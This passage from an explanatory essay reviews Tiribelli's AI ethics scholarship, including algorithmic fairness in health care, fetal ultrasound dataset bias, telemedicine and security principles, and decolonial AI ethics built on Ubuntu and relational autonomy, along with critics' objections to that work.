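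A practical advantage of this view is that researchers can measure whether final diagnoses are equally accurate across groups. Its weakness is that it relies on clinicians. In the hospital case, doctors had some say over who joined the programme, but Obermeyer's team found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Grote and Keeling themselves cite a criminal justice experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's risk scores adjusted them upwards more often for Black defendants.

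The two accounts differ most over opaque models. Pierson's team could not say which features of the knee their model relied on. Giovanola and Tiribelli want policymakers to prohibit a health-care algorithm when it cannot satisfy a patient's request for justification. If a justification must explain which features produced a score, policymakers would have to ban a tool that could get Black patients the surgery they need. If it is enough to say "the software compared your X-ray with those of people who reported severe pain", the tool can stay, but the right to justification then requires rather little. Giovanola and Tiribelli do not say which component should take priority when a model helps the worst-off and nobody can fully explain it. Grote and Keeling's view handles this case better, but Giovanola and Tiribelli's better explains why the patients in the hospital case were owed an answer,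 even if a doctor had later corrected their scores.

### Can an engineer test for it?

The biggest practical difficulty is that the three components don't amount to a test. Free toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 help developers measure and reduce bias, and a programmer can compare error rates in minutes from a table of predictions and outcomes, but the table doesn't show whether a patient has been respected as a particular individual. Even the simpler checks often come late. *Fairness as an afterthought*, an article on how developers and clinicians work together, attributes this to a lack of regulatory guidance and a confusing number of definitions, and reports that some developers run fairness tools only at the end, as a formality.

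Giovanola and Tiribelli reply in part that fairness must first be clearly defined. In *Beyond Bias and Discrimination*, a summary of the health-care paper, Tiribelli (2023) argues that a precise idea of fairness makes it harder for companies to use the word as a mere label. The paper itself suggests tools: interviews whose answers do not feed into a profile, algorithms that audit the original one for bias, and practical support for patients who contest a result. Giovanola and Tiribelli leave building and testing these tools to others.

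Parts of the account are easier to check than this suggests. An auditor could find out whether patients know they have been scored, whether they understand the explanation, and how many challenges lead to a correction. A hospital could compare rich and poor patients by how many complete a programme, as well as by how many are selected for it. Fair equality of relationship is harder to check. Researchers could survey patients about whether they felt respected, but patients may feel respected by a system that is still unfair. The idea could still be useful, since hospitals have long worked with informed consent, which no single number captures either.

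### Ultrasound, telemedicine and security

When Tiribelli works with engineers, she often looks for bias. In 2025 she, Giovanola and four biomedical and computer engineers, led by Maria Chiara Fiorentino, published a study of public fetal ultrasound datasets in *npj Digital Medicine*. Researchers use these datasets to train software that measures a fetus or checks for abnormalities. The team examined whom and what the images show and how hospitals had recorded them. The main problems were that the datasets represented the population poorly, covered too few medical conditions and differed in the ultrasound equipment used. The team recommended gathering images from more places and populations and designing models that account for differences between patients.

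A separate 2025 review, *Publicly available fetal ultrasound databases*, covers 14 collections, ranging from 25 video sequences to 15,728 images, and also finds gaps in demographic diversity and in cases of disease. HC18, a well-known set of fetal head images, illustrates both gaps. It contains 1,334 images from 551 women at a single Dutch hospital, and its makers included only fetuses without growth abnormalities. A model trained on HC18 could do very well on the dataset's own test images and still fail on the pregnancies where an accurate measurement matters most. Missing information about the mothers makes such failures harder to discover, because nobody can compare error rates between groups that the dataset does not record. As a result, researchers often cannot calculate the parity measures that Giovanola and Tiribelli find insufficient.

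Her 2023 paper on telemedicine, written with five co-authors for the *American Journal of Public Health*, proposes six principles for AI systems that provide care at a distance. It derives them by revising the usual AI ethics principles in light of bioethics, medical ethics and public health ethics. The revision matters because these fields give the same word different meanings. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, a 2026 review, gives the example of doing good and avoiding harm, which mostly means safe and accurate software in AI ethics, the welfare of the patient in medicine, and less illness across a population with as little infringement as possible in public health. A remote monitoring service could satisfy the first two and still fail the third if it reached only people with a good internet connection.

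*From AI security to ethical AI security* (Ilari, Tiribelli and Caruso, 2026), the most recent of these papers, extends the discussion to security. It proposes a framework for reducing risks in both ordinary AI and the hybrid quantum systems that Tiribelli studies in ThAI-MIA. To protect privacy, the researchers recommend encryption that should withstand quantum computers, especially homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. They also include bias testing and methods for explaining a model's results because, they argue, an attacker could exploit a biased model to harm a particular group. For example, an attacker could more easily harm patients with dark skin if a diagnostic system already made more mistakes with them.

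## Decolonial AI ethics and the work with Sabelo Mhlambi

Tiribelli's work on freedom and fairness relies mostly on European and American philosophers. Since 2023 she has argued that AI ethics as a whole relies on them too much. Her alternative, decolonial AI ethics, traces some harms of AI to the legacy of colonialism and revises ethical principles from the standpoint of the people who suffer those harms most. She began this work with Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist who wanted to base AI governance on Ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African ethical tradition which holds that a person is a person through other people.

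### Mhlambi on Ubuntu and AI

Mhlambi studies the ethics of technology in the developing world and builds tools to make AI more accessible to under-represented communities. Rutgers University (2021) introduced him at a talk as a fellow of two Harvard centres, the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy and the Berkman Klein Center. The Berkman Klein Center ran Media Cloud jointly with the MIT group that Tiribelli joined in 2020, so she and Mhlambi may have met in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

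Mhlambi's 2020 paper *From Rationality to Relationality* is about what makes someone a person. The traditional Western answer is the ability to reason, and he thinks the development of AI has depended on it. He objects that this answer has always left people out. Enlightenment thinkers used it to justify denying some people full standing because of their race or sex, and the resulting inequalities shaped the economies and institutions that now produce AI and its data. Because a machine seems rational, people overlook that it is copying old patterns of discrimination.

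In Mhlambi's account of Ubuntu, by contrast, people become persons by serving their community, and they can lose and regain that status (Wright, 2020, *Research summary*). It depends on whether they uphold social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Someone who damages these is still biologically human but is "not a person". Applying this idea to predictive policing, in which software uses past data to forecast crime, Mhlambi argues that the practice violates dignity because it reduces people to data points and separates them from their community. He also compares companies' search for new data with the colonisation of southern Africa, which Europeans justified in the name of progress.

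This idea of personhood is hard to reconcile with a theory of human rights, since rights matter most to people whom their community has condemned. As Dignum (2022) notes in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, an article Tiribelli cites, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz grounds human dignity in the capacity to relate to others communally, whereas Kantians ground it in the capacity for autonomy. Metz's version avoids the problem because people who behave badly still have the capacity to relate to others in this way.

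Mhlambi also helped to draft the Decolonial AI Manyfesto, a statement calling for historically marginalised groups to "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures". In an interview for Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), he said he does not think better data will fix AI's harms, because even a large and precise dataset represents society as it is. Before anyone collects data, engineers have decided which problem to solve, and investors have decided which systems to pay for. Most of the people the systems affect have no part in either decision. He mentioned Masakhane, a group of African researchers who build software for African languages instead of waiting for Google or Microsoft to do it.

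Mhlambi went too far when he said that more data "doesn't solve anything". A diagnostic model that fails on dark skin may well improve if its makers add pictures of dark skin. But more data would not help if nobody had funded a model of the disease that most worries a particular community. He accepts that giving people a say takes time, and told an interviewer that a process aiming at fairness and consensus will always be slow (Berkman Klein Center, 2020).

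### The argument about autonomy

Mhlambi and Tiribelli published *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023) in the philosophy journal *Topoi*. It has become one of her better-known papers, with 54 citations in Scopus. They argue as follows:

1. Popular AI ethics frameworks rely on a principle of autonomy to prevent harm, and they understand autonomy as rational self-determination.
2. This is only one idea of autonomy, which comes from the liberal mainstream of Western philosophy.
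3. It misses many ways in which AI can violate people's autonomy. It also misses a wider range of harms that are tied to colonisation and fall mainly on people who are already marginalised.
4. AI ethics should therefore adopt a relational idea of autonomy, drawn from moral philosophy and from Ubuntu.

Most of the evidence for the claim about existing frameworks comes from a 2019 survey in which Anna Jobin and colleagues compared more than 80 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Tiribelli reports that the guidelines describe autonomy in vague terms such as "self-determination", control over AI, or the freedom to withdraw consent. But she also quotes the survey's phrase "freedom from exploitation, manipulation, and surveillance". Exploitation is a relationship between people with unequal power, so at least some of the guidelines went beyond individual rational choice.

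Relational autonomy is the view that a person's self-government depends on social relations and conditions, not only on rational choice. Feminist philosophers developed it from the 1980s onwards, and they disagree about how strong this dependence is. On a moderate version, upbringing and social support help people acquire the skills to run their own lives. Marina Oshana defends a stronger version, in which a person's social position is part of autonomy itself. On Oshana's view, a wife who obeys her husband in everything is not autonomous, even if she has thought carefully about it and approves, because he still has the power to decide how she lives.

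A lending app shows what the relational view could add. Suppose a market trader with no access to a bank borrows through an app owned by a foreign company. She reads the terms and agrees to let the app copy her contacts, which the company uses to judge whether she will repay. If autonomy means rational self-determination, the company has respected hers. A relational account would also consider that she had nowhere else to borrow, that her contacts never agreed to this, and that nobody in her town can influence the company's rules. The arrangement would resemble colonialism because a foreign firm is again taking something valuable from a place whose people have little control over the terms.

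A liberal philosopher could also condemn the app, perhaps as exploitation or because the trader had too few options. Mhlambi and Tiribelli differ mainly in treating these facts as failures of autonomy, so the company cannot answer them by pointing to her consent. In a passage quoted in Mollema's *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024), they want people to "re-imagine AI and the entire ecosystem that produces it" and write that relational AI would give users and communities more power over their experiences online. That example is modest for such a large ambition, and Tiribelli had already asked for much of it in her design criteria for recommender systems.

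### A tension with moral freedom

Tiribelli restated the argument by herself in *Inequalities and artificial intelligence* (2023). There she calls limited the mainstream idea of autonomy as self-control through "reflective endorsement" of one's own reasons and preferences, although reflective endorsement is also the core of her own notion of moral freedom. Her earlier account already held that people get most of their values from others, so this was not simply a change of mind. In the 2023 article she also reports a stronger relational claim, that oppression can distort both people's options and their judgement of those options, in which case a choice that looks autonomous merely rationalises the oppression.

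If that is right, varied options and careful reflection may not be enough for moral freedom. Someone would have to decide when a person's circumstances are bad enough to discredit what she says she wants. Giving designers or governments that power is dangerous, and a decolonial theory has particular reason to avoid it, since colonial rulers often claimed their subjects could not judge their own interests. It is probably safest to use the relational claim as a reason to improve people's options, not to overrule their choices. The trader's lack of a bank would then be a reason to offer her fairer credit, but not to forbid her the loan.

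### Parity and the causes of unfairness

In the same article, Tiribelli argues that autonomy matters even more than fairness for reducing inequality. The usual principle of fairness requires AI systems to distribute opportunities without discrimination, which treats people as recipients. She emphasizes autonomy because she sees people as agents who need the power to use those opportunities.

She is also more critical of statistical measures of fairness than in her papers with Giovanola. In *Inequalities*, she writes that developers should avoid "parity models", which aim to make a system perform equally for each group. She cites a paper by Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell on "levelling down". For example, if software finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, a developer could equalise the rates by making it miss more cancers in the first group, which would help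 nobody. Tiribelli adds that even a harmless adjustment leaves the original inequality in place and can make it look legitimate.

She would instead use AI to investigate why a bias arises, what history of unequal power it reflects and who keeps it going. Although she does not use this example, the knee study that Grote and Keeling discuss shows how this might work, because it suggested that the standard grading scale missed causes of pain in Black patients.

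The proposal has two difficulties. First, researchers usually need to compare groups before they know there is anything to explain. Obermeyer's team discovered the fault in the hospital algorithm by comparing Black and White patients with the same score, so measuring parity can help reveal a problem even if parity is a poor goal. Second, Tiribelli expects AI to find hidden causes because it can detect correlations in huge amounts of data, but a correlation doesn't show who is responsible for an injustice. Finding that out takes historical and social research, and often access to company records.

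### Indigenous thought and Two-Eyed Seeing

Tiribelli has since extended this work beyond autonomy and beyond Africa. A 2025 paper deals with generative AI in the art sector. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance* (Oxford University Press, 2026), which focuses on personhood and identity, she argues that projects presented as AI "for people" or "for good" assume Western ideas of what a person is and what it means for an identity to flourish. As a result, she says, they overlook harms to Indigenous peoples and contribute to "epistemicide", the destruction of a people's ways of knowing.

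She compares those projects with Ubuntu, Mapuche thought and mātauranga Māori. The Mapuche are an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, and their ethics of Az Mapu is a body of customary norms for keeping people, land and spirits in balance. Mātauranga Māori is the knowledge of the Māori of New Zealand, in which genealogy ties people to their ancestors and to the land. Tiribelli concludes that the central relational values of all three traditions are largely missing from mainstream AI ethics, and that current ways of designing and using AI undermine those values.

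A traditional Māori facial tattoo can record its wearer's ancestry. An image generator could cause this kind of harm by putting a similar pattern on a stranger's face. That may break no privacy rule, since the pattern need not reveal anything about a particular person, but many Māori would still object that it turns a family's identity into decoration.

Tiribelli proposes "Two-Eyed Seeing" as a way to bring these traditions together with Western ethics. Albert Marshall, a Mi'kmaq elder in eastern Canada, introduced the phrase in the early 2000s. It means learning to see through the strengths of Indigenous knowledge with one eye and those of Western knowledge with the other, and using both eyes together. Neither kind of knowledge has to meet the other's standards to be accepted as valid.

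Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has done something similar in practice. It collected about 300 hours of speech to train software that transcribes the Māori language. It used ordinary machine learning methods, but treated itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and adopted a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit from their use.

Two-Eyed Seeing is less helpful when the two views conflict. A Māori woman might want to give her DNA to a company that trains medical AI, while her relatives object that it also belongs to them and their ancestors. A Western ethics of consent would normally let her decide, but an ethics built on genealogy might not. Under Two-Eyed Seeing, the company would have to listen to both sides, which is better than hearing only one, but the approach doesn't settle who should prevail.

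### Does Ubuntu change anything?

A common complaint about this literature is that writers praise Ubuntu and then recommend what they would have recommended anyway. *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), an Afrika Techno Policy essay republished by the University of Cape Town, describes a typical pattern in which an author lists the familiar problems of AI, introduces Ubuntu as a cure for individualism, and stops before showing how it would change a decision. The essay makes an exception for work on consent and privacy, where relational thinking does change the analysis, because data about one person can reveal things about others, and some authors propose that communities govern data as a shared resource. In the lending example, the company would need some form of agreement from both the trader and her contacts or their community.

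*Beyond the Algorithm*, an article on clinical AI in Africa, gives the example of a system that correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends a proven treatment, but without accounting for her family obligations, her religion or whether she could keep to the treatment. From an Ubuntu perspective, the recommendation may be inadequate even though it is accurate. A good doctor anywhere would probably agree, but a developer who took the point seriously would have to test whether patients and families could use the advice, as well as whether it was accurate.

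In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Yilma (2025) makes a more damaging criticism, arguing that the content of Ubuntu is too unclear to guide AI ethics. Yilma names Mhlambi and Tiribelli among the scholars who turn to Ubuntu, and argues that writers explain it with general words, such as "solidarity" and "consensus", that are not specifically African. Of the five national AI strategies that African governments had published in English, Yilma found that only Benin's drew on Ubuntu, and only indirectly. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics includes a passage on human interconnectedness that its drafters added partly to reflect Ubuntu, but Yilma notes that the passage does not explain how the idea applies to AI.

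Poor uptake by governments does not show that an ethical idea is wrong, and AI ethics principles such as fairness are vague too. But Mhlambi and Tiribelli criticise the mainstream principle of autonomy partly for being unhelpful in practice, so their alternative needs to be more helpful. Their case is strongest on consent. On most other questions, they have shown that an Ubuntu-based ethics would involve asking about relationships and power, but not yet what it would require a developer to do.

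### Western sources and oppressive communities

St Johns raises a different objection in *Against Relationality*, a reply to the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, whose relational ethics Tiribelli cites with approval. St Johns argues that Birhane blames Western rationality for AI's harms while borrowing heavily from Western thinkers. Even the concept of "lived experience", which Birhane wants to put first, comes from the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey. Western writers such as Hannah Arendt also criticised the links between rationality and empire long ago.

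This objection applies less to Tiribelli, because she openly combines Ubuntu with Western feminist and communitarian philosophy and aims her criticism at the Western "mainstream". But if European and American philosophers had already worked out relational autonomy, part of the problem is that AI ethicists read too narrowly even within their own tradition. That may be changing, since *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, an article on how AI affects decisions, treats relational autonomy as one of three basic conceptions, alongside agency and authenticity.

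St Johns also defends statistics, because without them nobody could show that Black women have the highest rate of pregnancy complications. Tiribelli can accept this, since her proposal depends on analysing large amounts of data about inequality.

The charge that communities can oppress their own members is harder to answer. St Johns points out that Ubuntu and other African traditions have often included patriarchy and a belief in natural hierarchy. Some defenders of Ubuntu agree that this is a problem. *Beyond a buzzword* discusses work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who criticise patriarchal readings of Ubuntu from an African feminist position. They also note that women farmers and carers are often harmed by the mines and electronic waste sites on which AI depends. If a company asked "the community" for consent to use its data, it might hear only from senior men.

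Tiribelli's feminist sources help here, because on their view a relationship supports autonomy only if it leaves a person able to speak and act for herself. Forst's right to justification, which Tiribelli uses in her work on fairness, is even more useful. It could apply to communities as well as to algorithms, so that elders who made a rule about data would owe each member a reason she could accept or contest. This would protect a dissenter, but it would also let a German philosopher's principle override Indigenous custom. A decolonial ethicist may find that uncomfortable, though it seems better than leaving the dissenter unprotected.

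Mollema, by contrast, criticises the project as not ambitious enough. Mhlambi and Tiribelli hold that colonised peoples had such different experiences that a single framework for undoing the effects of colonisation would be "infeasible". Mollema replies that AI and capitalism are global, and that separate local efforts will fail unless they share a common project. Mollema proposes "disenclosure", a term from the philosopher Achille Mbembe, which here means removing the political, ecological and intellectual borders that AI creates or strengthens. In her 2026 article, Tiribelli moves partway towards Mollema's position, as she now wants a global framework that keeps several kinds of knowledge within it. This is consistent with the earlier view if the framework sets out how different traditions should deal with one another without imposing one set of values on them all.

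### Long-term risks from AI

Tiribelli comments briefly on long-term risk in *Inequalities*, writing that a first wave of AI ethics was mainly "speculating on long-term concerns" and that the field has since moved on to making today's systems fairer and more trustworthy. She does not say which concerns she means or argue that they are mistaken, but her wording suggests she considers them less urgent than present inequality.

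The remark oversimplifies the history. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published "Bias in Computer Systems" in 1996, well before most academic work on the long-term dangers of AI, and researchers have continued to study both subjects. The division is also less sharp than she implies. Her question about whose values AI systems should follow also applies to much more powerful systems, where a wrong answer could be harder to correct.
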